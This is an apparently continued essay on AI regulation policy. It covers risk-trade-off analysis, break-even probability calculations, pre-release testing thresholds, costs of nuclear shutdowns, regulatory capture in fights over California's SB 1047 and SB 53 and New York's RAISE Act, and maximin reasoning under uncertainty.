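Regulators do not always have to accept one risk to reduce another. Wiener's "risk protection frontier" is a curve showing the most protection a society can get against a countervailing risk at each level of protection against the target risk. Weakening the inflation of 1990s airbags saved more children but fewer adults, which is a move along the curve. "Smart" airbags that adjust to the person in the seat protect both groups better, so they shift the curve outward. Wiener calls this a risk-superior move. Requiring children to sit in the back was another, and it needed no new technology.

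As an alternative to the licensing rule, the agency could let vetted security teams use a new model for three months before anyone else. Defenders would have time to repair the flaws found with the model, and criminals would not get it any earlier. Compared with a three-month wait for everyone, this should reduce both hacking and the harm from delay. It would no longer be risk-superior if a vetted team leaked the model, so the agency would have to weigh that risk against the value of the repairs.

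### The break-even probability

When no such measure exists, a government has to decide whether the protection is worth the harm. It can work out how likely the disaster would have to be to justify the rule. Let *p* be the yearly probability of the disaster without the rule, *L* the loss if it happens, and *e* the share of the risk that the rule removes. Let *C* be the rule's yearly cost and *K* its yearly countervailing harm, both in money.

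Without the rule, the expected loss is *pL* a year. With it, the expected loss falls to *p*(1 − *e*)*L*, but society also bears *C* and *K*. The rule is worth adopting if

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C* + *K*,

so the break-even probability is

*p*\* = (*C* + *K*) / (*e* × *L*).

Suppose a rule costs $2 billion a year and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a fifth. If the rule has no side effects, it breaks even when the yearly chance of disaster without it is 2 / (0.2 × 1,000), or 1 percent. If it also causes $3 billion of harm a year, the break-even chance rises to 5 / 200, or 2.5 percent. Over ten years, a yearly chance of 1 percent becomes nearly 10 percent, and 2.5 percent becomes about 22 percent. Someone who puts the chance of disaster in the next decade at 15 percent should therefore support the rule if it has no side effects but oppose it if it causes the additional harm.

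All these figures are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. The table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time, starting from the version with side effects.

| Change | Break-even yearly probability |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Countervailing harm is $10 billion instead of $3 billion | 6% |
| The rule removes 5 percent of the risk instead of 20 percent | 10% |
| The disaster would cost $100 trillion instead of $1 trillion | 0.025% |

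A modest delay could account for the $10 billion in the second row. If each year's new model is worth $40 billion a year more than the last, and licensing delays each one by three months, the yearly loss is a quarter of $40 billion.

The share of the risk that a rule removes is the easiest figure to get wrong, because it must subtract any risk the rule adds. In the earlier example, a ban on more capable AI removed only about 17 percent of the total risk once secret projects were included. In the less favourable version, the ban increased the total risk, so the share was negative and no probability of catastrophe would have justified the ban. An analyst who has already subtracted the danger from secret projects should not count it again as countervailing harm.

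The last row of the table helps to explain why people who worry about extinction support costly rules even at low probabilities. If the loss is large enough, almost any chance of it seems to justify almost any expense. But this holds only if the rule cannot cause a disaster of its own. Suppose the rule adds a probability *q* of a different catastrophe just as bad as the first. The countervailing harm then includes *qL*, and with no other side effects the break-even probability becomes

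*p*\* = *C* / (*e* × *L*) + *q* / *e*.

As the loss grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second does not change. If the rule removes a fifth of the risk and *q* is 0.1 percent, the break-even probability never falls below 0.5 percent. Wiener thinks that threats to all of civilisation make the strongest case for precaution, but adds that governments must still assess such trade-offs between catastrophes.

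### When nobody knows the probability

Applying the formula only requires judging whether *p* is above or below the break-even point, which is often easier than estimating *p* exactly. If every serious estimate of the yearly risk lies between 0.01 and 0.5 percent, a rule that breaks even at 2.5 percent fails whichever estimate is right.

The decision is harder when the range of estimates includes the break-even point. Suppose some experts put the yearly chance at 0.1 percent and others at 5 percent. In the 2.5 percent example, the rule loses $4.8 billion a year if the first group is right and gains $5 billion if the second group is. An official who trusts the groups equally can average their estimates to get 2.55 percent, and the rule just passes. That average is close to half of the higher estimate, and the lower one hardly affects it. If the first group had said 0.01 percent, the average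 would have been 2.505 percent. So the decision depends mostly on how much the official trusts the more worried experts.

Under Knightian uncertainty, no one can justify a particular set of those weights, so there is no average to compare with the break-even point. The calculation can still show what supporters of a rule have to believe. A legislator who backs a rule with a break-even probability of 10 percent a year should be able to explain why a disaster is at least that likely, or why the decision should not depend on likelihood.

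### False positives, false negatives and the value of testing

A government can often test a product before deciding whether to regulate it, but it must then choose how bad a result should be before it steps in. It can err by regulating a danger that isn't real (a false positive) or by failing to regulate one that is (a false negative). Signal detection theory gives the threshold that minimizes the expected harm from these two errors.

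Let *p* now be the chance that a product is harmful. Let *A* be the extra cost of restricting the product if it is safe, and *B* the extra cost of allowing it if it is harmful. The regulator should restrict the product when the test result is more than *t* times as likely for a harmful product as for a safe one, where

*t* = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (*A* / *B*).

If a tenth of products are harmful and a false negative is nine times as bad as a false positive, *t* is 1. The regulator should then restrict any product whose result is more typical of harmful products than of safe ones.

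When one kind of error is far worse than the other, the test can become nearly irrelevant. Suppose a false negative is 900 times as bad as a false positive, so that *t* is 0.01. Suppose also that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for safe products and on *d* for harmful ones, so a larger *d* means a more informative test. The cutoff is then *d*/2 + ln(*t*)/*d*. With *d* at 1, it is about −4.1, and more than 99.99 percent of safe products score above it. In this red zone, the regulator would restrict practically everything, so it might as well act without waiting for the test. If a false positive is instead 11 times as bad as a false negative, the cutoff is about 5.1, and the regulator should allow practically everything, which is the green zone. In the amber zone between them, the result can change the decision, so it makes sense to wait and monitor.

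A better test widens the amber zone. If *d* is 3 and a false negative is still 900 times as bad as a false positive, the cutoff is close to zero. Nearly half of safe products now pass, but only about one harmful product in 800 does. With a useless test the amber zone disappears, and people choose red or green according to which error they fear more. This may explain some of the polarisation over AI. Tests before release are so unreliable that people who disagree about how bad each error is have little evidence to help them agree.

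How much evidence a measure needs depends on how much harm it would do if it proved unnecessary. An unnecessary ban does a lot of harm, while an unnecessary duty to report incidents is only a nuisance, so the same evidence about the same model can justify the duty but not the ban. A restriction is also harder to justify when it creates risks of its own, because those risks add to the harm if the restriction proves unnecessary and reduce the benefit if the danger is real.

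Regulatory sandboxes let a regulator stay in the amber zone, between approving a product and banning it. A sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company offers a new product to a limited number of people for a limited time. The limits reduce the harm done if the regulator has wrongly judged the product safe, and the trial gives the regulator better information. This works well for a program that reads chest X-rays, because the regulator can list the ways it might fail and estimate how much harm each would do.

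This approach works less well for a general-purpose model, whose users include careless people and criminals, some of them using hijacked accounts. Without a full list of what these users might do with the model, the regulator cannot estimate the harm from either error, so it cannot tell which zone the model is in. The approach still works for a particular application, such as a hospital triage tool built on a general-purpose model. The difficulty of foreseeing misuse is a good argument against treating success in a sandbox as proof that a frontier model is safe, but a weaker one against limited trials. A cap on users reduces the damage even from unforeseen misuse, at least until someone steals or publishes the model. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) also gives a formal argument for flexible limits, under which the regulator widens or narrows the sandbox only as its belief about the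 technology's safety changes.

### Nuclear shutdowns in Germany and Japan

The best measurements of what a precaution can cost come from nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its seventeen reactors almost at once and two more by 2017. *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that these closures cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of the cost was the increased risk of death from air pollution, because coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output.

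The economists could not isolate the effect of the closures by comparing pollution before and after 2011, because Germany more than doubled its renewable capacity in the same years. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and power plants, and used it to predict how much each plant would have produced with and without the closures. Coal output would have fallen without the closures, but it stayed roughly constant between 2010 and 2017, so the harm was not visible in the annual totals.

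The study's design is strong because politics, rather than a change in the economics of nuclear power, caused the closures. The size of the effect is less certain. A 2020 working paper by Jarvis and colleagues put the cost at $12 billion a year, well above the published range. Headlines such as the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* relied on that draft. A later analysis of hourly generation data, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, also found that the closures led to avoidable carbon emissions.

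Suppose, for illustration, that a serious accident would have cost €500 billion and that the closures removed the whole risk at those reactors. Using the published range in the break-even formula, we find that the phase-out breaks even if the yearly chance of an accident there was between 0.6 and 1.6 percent, or one accident every 60 to 170 years. Jarvis and colleagues concluded that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the benefits exceeded the costs. Even so, more than 81 percent of German residents supported the policy in a 2015 survey.

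The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied another way precaution can cause harm. After the Fukushima accident, all of Japan's reactors stopped, and utilities replaced them with imported fossil fuels and raised electricity prices by as much as 38 percent in some regions. By comparing regions, the economists estimated that higher prices led households to use less electricity and caused at least 1,280 additional deaths in very cold weather from 2011 to 2014, in cities with about 28 percent of Japan's population. Officials had attributed 1,232 deaths to the evacuation around Fukushima. The estimate leaves out any deaths from the additional air pollution.

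Both cases came just after a real accident, so they are not examples of precaution without a warning. They are better evidence of what happens when a government removes a technology without asking what people will use instead. Germany could have closed coal plants first and kept its reactors running longer, with much less harm to health. Supporters of an AI restriction have to answer the same question about substitutes, and it is harder for them because economists know what a coal plant emits but can only guess at the benefits of an unreleased AI model.

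### What AI rules have cost so far

The evidence about AI rules is much weaker. Legal duties on frontier developers are recent, and many of those developers already tested their models and wrote safety plans voluntarily. A law's cost is only the extra spending it causes, which can't be determined from a company's total compliance spending.

Forecasts of compliance costs are easier to find than measurements. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for high-risk AI, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A company that already had such a system would pay far less. The estimates predate the final version of the EU's AI Act, fit hiring tools and medical devices better than frontier models, and do not account for delay.

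In the spring of 2023, Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks on privacy grounds. Because the ban was sudden, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky could treat it as a rough experiment, comparing programmers in Italy with those in other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In an early version of their work, with over 8,000 users, output in Italy fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, while the use of tools to get around the block increased. In a later version, with over 36,000 users, experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code.

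The comparison with other countries makes this decent evidence about a short ban. But the models of 2023 were far less capable than today's, and programmers could easily evade the block, so it is poor evidence about the harm of restricting AI now. The change between versions is also a reason to be cautious about any single estimate.

Research from 2025 and 2026 on costs is more about design than measured effects. According to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025), most companies that join one of the Act's sandboxes get no relief from existing law and no certificate that their product complies with it. They may also fear what regulators will find. Companies might therefore stay away, which would leave the Act's main concession to innovation with little effect. This prediction is plausible, but confirming it would require counts of applications.

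So in a break-even calculation for an AI law, the figure for *C* is uncertain and the one for *K* is close to a guess. That weakens any claim that a particular AI law costs too much or that it is cheap.

### How often regulators chase dangers that are not real

Critics of precaution often cite long lists of false alarms. In 2007 Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner checked such claims by searching the literature and interviewing experts. They collected 88 alleged false positives and concluded that only four were genuine: a response to southern corn leaf blight, the American swine flu campaign of 1976, restrictions on saccharin, and limits on food irradiation. In many of the others, the danger was real, scientists had not settled the matter, or the government had never regulated the supposed danger.

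This is a strong reply to the claim that precaution mostly targets imaginary dangers. But it does not show that precautionary rules are wrong less than 5 percent of the time, because the 88 cases were accusations, not a sample of all such rules. A drug or an AI product that a company abandoned because of a rule would probably not appear on a list of such accusations.

The review also treats trade-offs between risks as a separate category, so a rule against a real danger is not a false positive even if it does more harm than good. Nuclear accidents are a real danger, so the German phase-out could not be a false positive under this definition. The review therefore leaves most of Wiener's criticism unanswered.

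The 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign shows why acting on a false alarm may not be a mistake. American officials feared a pandemic and vaccinated about 45 million people. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine caused roughly one additional case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, for every 100,000 people who received it, or about 450 cases. A government that protects against unlikely disasters will usually find afterwards that the protection was not needed, just as most people never claim on their fire insurance. It is fairer to judge the decision by whether the chance of a pandemic, as officials could estimate it at the time, was high enough for the expected benefits of vaccination to outweigh its harms and costs. Even if it was, stockpiling the vaccine and waiting for signs of spread might have been better.

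### Side benefits and the cost of acting late

In 2002 the law professors Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz argued that risk trade-off analysis is biased because its users look for a rule's harmful side effects and overlook the helpful ones. For example, a rule that closes coal plants to slow climate change also gives people nearby cleaner air. Wiener agrees that a full analysis must include such benefits, and says that he and Graham had already made the point in 1995. The objection therefore counts more against how people use the method than against the method itself.

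Side benefits worth *S* a year reduce the formula's numerator to *C* + *K* − *S*. If they were worth $4 billion a year, the rule that broke even at 2.5 percent would break even at 0.5 percent. If the side benefits exceed the costs and countervailing harms combined, the rule is worth having even if the disaster is impossible. Some AI measures may have side benefits this large. A developer that protects its models from theft also protects its customers' data. Incident reports that could reveal a model escaping human control would also reveal ordinary fraud and faulty software.

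Waiting for proof can also cause harm. *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001), from the European Environment Agency, collects cases in which governments acted long after the first signs of harm. A British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain did not complete its ban until 1999. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. The book cites a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, when the link between asbestos and a deadly cancer was plausible but unproven, would have spared the country about 34,000 victims and €19 billion. The agency chose its cases knowing how they ended, so they show that failing to act on an early warning can do great harm, but not how often such warnings are right.

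Delay can also make a rule less effective. Suppose a duty to secure frontier models against theft removes 20 percent of a risk if it takes effect before criminals obtain the models, but only 5 percent if it takes effect afterwards. With the other figures in the example unchanged, the break-even probability rises from 2.5 to 10 percent a year. A government that waits for better evidence may find that the danger is more likely than it thought, perhaps 6 percent a year, but that the rule is no longer worth its cost.

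Wiener generally responds to uncertainty by recommending rules that officials review and revise as they learn. He concedes that revising rules hurts companies that invested on the basis of the old ones. He also sees a limit to learning from experience, because nobody could revise the rules after a catastrophe that ended civilisation. The government has to act on such risks beforehand, using estimates that it can never check against the event.

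## Who benefits when rules rest on thin evidence

If nobody can check an estimate of a danger, people who would benefit from a rule can exaggerate the danger, and people the rule would burden can play it down. Critics of precaution usually worry about the first group because they fear regulatory capture, in which private interests shape rules or regulators to serve themselves instead of the public.

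Sunstein makes this point in a single sentence of his 2003 article, where he says that European farmers invoke precaution to stifle American competitors, who are far more likely to use genetically modified crops. The fuller argument comes from public choice economics, which assumes that officials, voters and companies pursue their own interests in politics much as they do in markets. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often welcome strict regulation, such as licensing, because it keeps new competitors out.

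### How weak evidence might lead to capture

Suppose an agency fears that advanced AI models will help terrorists build biological weapons, but no test shows which models could do so. When a harm has been measured, the evidence limits what a rule can plausibly cover. Anyone who wanted an unusually strict or lax limit on arsenic, for example, had to argue against studies of its effects on people. Without comparable evidence about AI, the agency can defend a rule that covers three models or three hundred, and some of those rules will suit particular companies much better than others.

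A legislature that can't tell which version of a rule is best will probably leave the choice to officials, which gives companies a reason to court them. The officials also have to learn how the models work, and the developers know the most about that. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is especially likely in AI because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Even honest advice from developers can distort a rule, because engineers naturally recommend the tests that their own company already runs.

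Many compliance costs are about the same for a large company as for a small one. For example, a rule might make every developer spend $10 million a year on testing, security and paperwork.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 20% |
| Yearly profit before the rule | $3 billion | $7.5 million |
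| Yearly profit after the rule | $2.99 billion | A loss of $2.5 million |

Suppose complying with a rule costs a large developer $10 million and forces a small one with $50 million in revenue to close. If all the small developer's customers move to the large one, which keeps 30 cents of each additional dollar as profit, the large developer gains $15 million and ends up $5 million better off after compliance costs. It breaks even if it wins two-thirds of those customers. If the rule exempts small developers, the small one stays in business and the large one pays $10 million without gaining its customers.

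There is reason to expect more regulatory capture when evidence is weak, but capture can also happen when evidence is good or when nobody claims there is a danger. For decades American regulators protected airlines from competition by controlling fares. Weak evidence also helps companies that want no rule at all, as it helped the tobacco industry.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, is the best-known account of how private interests and public causes combine. In 1976 Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected to teach the regulators some economics, but many of them already knew it. He was more surprised to find that companies did not always oppose costly rules, and that some were afraid he would get rid of them.

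Bruce Yandle's example is a law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for it out of conviction. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because it shuts down their legal competitors for a day. Officials are content because the law is easy to administer. The two groups don't have to cooperate or even like each other. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, which the bootleggers can't, and the bootleggers have money to spend on politics.

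The Baptists may be right about the Sunday law even though bootleggers profit from it. A legislator judging the law would want to know how much drinking it prevents and how much it only moves to illegal sellers. Likewise, if an AI rule drives out small developers, the break-even calculation should include the loss of competition as part of the countervailing harm, but the rule may still be worth having.

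In AI, the Baptists would be researchers and campaigners who sincerely fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be large developers that can easily afford to comply. If the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory fits, large developers should support strict rules, and small ones should oppose them.

### What policy experts feared in early 2024

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with people who had observed AI companies' political activity. They define capture as a policy that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest, so lobbying alone does not count. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. The participants were current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, mostly in the United States. The researchers contacted nobody who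 then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed participants a table of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most. Two of the researchers then independently sorted the transcripts by theme.

Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academic research in 10. A company sets the agenda when, for example, it publishes its own safety policy and lawmakers treat that policy as the model for a law. Most of the experts worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. An economist said such barriers don't matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. The $10 million in the example above would add 1 percent to that cost. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American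 AI policy.

The study is good evidence of what informed outsiders thought, but 17 interviews with people chosen partly for convenience cannot show how often capture happens, and the table may have suggested some of their answers. Leaving out company employees removed an obvious bias, but also the people who knew most about what the companies wanted. One expert's view, now outdated, was that developers weren't trying to build barriers against competitors because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. By August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, so the leading companies now have much more to protect.

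The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports later research that found 27 established patterns of corporate capture in news articles about large AI events. News articles can show that companies tried to influence a policy, but they seldom show that the public got a worse policy as a result.

### The fights over SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 1047 was the first big test of these predictions. State Senator Scott Wiener (a different person from Jonathan Wiener) proposed the bill in 2024 to make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. The Baptists were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (a research nonprofit) and the advocacy group Economic Security California, which were among the bill's sponsors, according to The American Prospect.

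Most of the supposed bootleggers opposed the bill. Pluribus News reported that Google, OpenAI and Meta attacked it while insisting that they supported reasonable regulation. Fortune (2024) listed other critics, including the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, startups and open-source groups. So large and small companies mostly agreed. Opponents said that the bill would endanger startups and open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify.

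Two developers were exceptions. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, endorsed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and got some. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Some people counted this as support and others as neutrality. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

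*SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account by a supporter of the bill, says that opposition from three of the biggest AI companies proved the charge of regulatory capture "exactly wrong". That goes a little too far, because their opposition shows that those three did not expect to profit from the bill, but Anthropic or xAI might have.

In 2025 Senator Wiener returned with SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while trade groups including the Consumer Technology Association opposed it. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025) lists OpenAI as an opponent and notes that Meta called the bill a step in the right direction after it passed. The bill passed the Senate 37 to 0 and the Assembly 45 to 7 (California Legislature, 2025), and became law.

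New York's RAISE Act puts similar duties on large developers, and the fight over it continued into the 2026 elections. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the act, ran in a Democratic congressional primary in New York City. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates), spent more than $8.1 million against him. A rival network, Public First, spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the act.

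Leading the Future, which wants light national regulation in place of state laws, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money goes to elections.

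AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. The industry's money backed both sides of the debate over regulation, which doesn't fit a simple story of companies buying either strict rules or freedom from rules. The spending also achieved less than the donors hoped. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Senate candidate who lost, and Stan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

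### Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

Anthropic is the developer that best fits Yandle's theory, because it supports rules that would bind its competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

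Anthropic replied a week later with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). Amodei pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He also said Anthropic would prefer a single national standard, and that it had no reason to harm startups because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

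The exemption is a good answer to the claim about startups. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $7 billion a year, 14 times the threshold, so the law spared companies much smaller than Anthropic. The argument about customers is weaker. A startup that builds a product on Anthropic's models is a customer, but one that trains its own model is a competitor, and a company could easily want more customers and fewer competitors.

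Anthropic could also gain at the expense of competitors its own size. Senator Wiener's office said that SB 53 turned leading developers' voluntary commitments into law to create "a level playing field". Suppose the law requires safety work that costs $10 million a year. A company that already does all of it pays nothing extra, while a rival that spends only $2 million must spend another $8 million. A former congressional staffer described this motive to Wei and colleagues. But the public may gain too, because without the law a careful company bears a cost that its careless rivals avoid. These facts are consistent with a selfish motive, a sincere one, or both.

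Sacks also has an interest, since venture capitalists invest in the startups he was defending. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies and investors who complain about capture when the complaint serves them. These interests are a reason to check the accusation, but they don't make it false.

Sacks, who had left the post by then, repeated the charge in August 2026. Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks then warned that a federal AI agency would create long queues for model approval. Kahn accepted that large companies find it easier to comply, but noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules. That comparison is weaker than it seems, because developing a frontier model costs far more than opening a restaurant.

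### How delay can also serve an industry

In *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016), the legal scholar Matthew Wansley describes the opposite danger, that American agencies wait to regulate a new technology because they lack the facts to justify a rule. To make one, an agency usually has to publish a proposal, respond to comments, show that the benefits justify the costs and then defend its reasoning in court.

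While an agency waits for evidence, the industry changes. At first it may consist of small companies with no lobbyists or trade association. As they grow, they merge, organise, get to know officials, and employ people who will oppose anything that threatens their jobs. The public may also become attached to the product. About 5 million Americans had mobile phone subscriptions in 1990, so if phones had turned out to cause cancer, the government could have restricted them much more easily then than today. By the time the agency has its evidence, it may no longer have the political power to act, so companies that understand this have a reason to ask for more research.

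Wansley proposes letting agencies temporarily stop or limit a new technology while they run experiments on it. He anticipates the objection that established companies would use such a pause to block newcomers, and replies that these companies also want a share of new markets. Big tobacco companies, for example, could have tried to get e-cigarettes banned, but they eventually launched their own brands or bought e-cigarette startups. Wansley admits, though, that nobody knows what they would have done if a temporary pause had been available.

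He also says he cannot prove his general claim, only support it with cases, mainly fracking and e-cigarettes. The second case became less convincing within months, when the Food and Drug Administration extended its tobacco rules to e-cigarettes. Delay had not made regulation impossible, although it may have weakened the rules.

### Which account fits the AI record

So far, Wansley's account of delay fits AI better than Stigler's account of strict rules. Stigler's theory predicts that the largest companies will ask for demanding rules that small rivals can't meet. Google, OpenAI and Meta did the opposite in 2024. The large developer that most clearly supported SB 53 also wanted small companies exempted from it.

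The industry has also organised much as Wansley would predict. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington more than doubled in 2023, and that industry had hired 85 percent of them. KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* reported that OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento in spring 2024. About a year later, OpenAI's president was helping to fund a $100 million campaign network.

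But this account fits AI only loosely. Google, Meta and Microsoft had experienced lobbyists long before they sold chatbots, so there was never a time when the whole AI industry was politically weak. The industry has also failed to stop the laws in California and New York. A company's opposition to a bill is evidence of capture only if the bill would have served the public. SB 1047 may have had real defects, in which case the lobbying against it did some good.

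Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies whose work AI threatens are another group of possible bootleggers, though they get less attention. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that they would put more pressure on an AI regulator than technology companies, which have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. This is closer to Sunstein's example, in which farmers used precaution against a rival technology. A lawyers' association that wants AI legal advice banned as unsafe may be right about the errors, but it also has fees to protect. Such groups would gain a great deal from a general duty to prove that AI is safe, but little from rules limited to catastrophic risks from frontier models.

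### Safeguards against both kinds of capture

An exemption for small developers spares them the fixed costs of compliance and removes much of the reason for a large company to want a burdensome rule. But it would not cover a small company that built or acquired a dangerous model. It also creates a sudden jump in costs at the threshold. If the $10 million duty in the earlier example begins at $500 million in revenue, a company that grows from $499 million to $501 million takes on a cost five times as large as its added revenue. A legislature can soften this by phasing the duties in. It should also watch who sets the threshold, since one expert told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by raising the amount of computing power at which a model counts as advanced.

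A duty to publish reasons makes favouritism easier to spot, especially if officials must say who supplied their evidence and what the rule will cost companies of different sizes. But it can also cause the delay that Wansley describes. American law requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, but courts have interpreted this to require reasoned answers to every important comment. Companies can then overwhelm an agency with comments. This came up as a problem in AI in only one of the 17 interviews in the 2024 study, although the United States had hardly any AI rules to comment on at the time. A sensible compromise is to require officials to publish their evidence but limit how much they must write in reply to comments. Wansley would let courts review when a temporary pause starts and ends and what it covers, but not the details of the experiments.

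Independent technical staff help against both kinds of capture, because officials who can test a model themselves depend less on what its developer tells them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, designed its own hacking tests and published the results, for example. Wei and colleagues recommend building up such expertise in government and civil society, with funding from outside the industry. The main difficulty is keeping the staff, because AI companies want the same people, and an official who hopes to work for one may hesitate to offend it. Some of the experts also said that companies help to pay for technical posts inside government, which means the staff in those posts aren't independent of the industry.

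Expiry dates are harder to judge. Yandle points out that rules are hard to repeal once people have fought for them, so an expiry date forces a rule's beneficiaries to win the argument again. On Wansley's account, however, the industry will be stronger by then and may block a renewal that the public needs. The pauses he proposes are themselves temporary, and when the experiments end, an agency must either make a proper rule or lift the pause. That works for a technology that an agency can study safely, but he accepts that experiments on catastrophic risks may be impossible or unethical. A pause on frontier AI could therefore expire before regulators know how dangerous the technology is.

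How long a rule should last depends on what it does. A ban or licensing requirement can shut out competitors for as long as it is in force, so it should expire early unless the legislature votes to keep it. A duty to report incidents does little to protect established companies from competition and produces the evidence legislators will need for that vote, so it should last longer than the restrictions.

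## Choosing under unknown probabilities: the worst-case rule and Sunstein's exception

A legislature that must act before anyone knows how dangerous frontier AI is may have no usable probability to compare with the break-even point. It can still decide if every serious estimate falls on the same side of that point. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which discusses AI along with other hazards, Sunstein considers a harder case. A technology's harms and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion or more, the harms might include human extinction, and there is no basis for assigning probabilities to any of these outcomes.

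Sunstein considers it arbitrary for officials to treat every possibility as equally likely. An official who lists two possibilities for AI, catastrophe and no catastrophe, would put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent. A colleague who divides "no catastrophe" into great benefits, modest benefits and no effect would put it at 25 percent, even though both know the same things about AI.

Officials could also wait for better information. American guidance on regulatory analysis allowed agencies to defer a decision while they gathered data, but warned that delay has costs too. Sunstein adds that an agency without enough information to decide probably can't estimate the cost of waiting either.

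### Maximin and Rawls's three conditions

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of the other possible outcomes or how likely any of them is. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives an example in which option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects B, which seems sensible if you know nothing about the odds. If you knew that A had a 99.99999 percent chance of paying out, you might well prefer A.

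The philosopher John Rawls made the rule famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he used it to argue about how people would design a society if they didn't know what place they would have in it. He did not recommend it for ordinary decisions. He thought it plausible when three conditions hold:

1. The chooser has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The chooser cares little about gaining anything above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
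3. The rejected options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three conditions hold to a high degree, and he called maximin a rule of thumb for special circumstances.

### Gardiner's core principle

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Gardiner turned Rawls's conditions into a limited rule for regulators. When all three hold, the government should take precautions to avoid the worst case. The rule is much narrower than strong precaution. For instance, it would not require lengthy testing of a promising cancer drug, because patients care a great deal about the gains they would give up.

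Gardiner thought climate change met the conditions because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. He said the same of genetically modified crops, and the political theorist Jon Elster had earlier applied maximin to nuclear power. Sunstein remarks that the crop and nuclear power examples now look badly out of date, which is a reason to be less confident that AI belongs on the list. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's single principle. That is a good reason to doubt that his principle is the core of all precaution, but the rule could still be right where its conditions hold.

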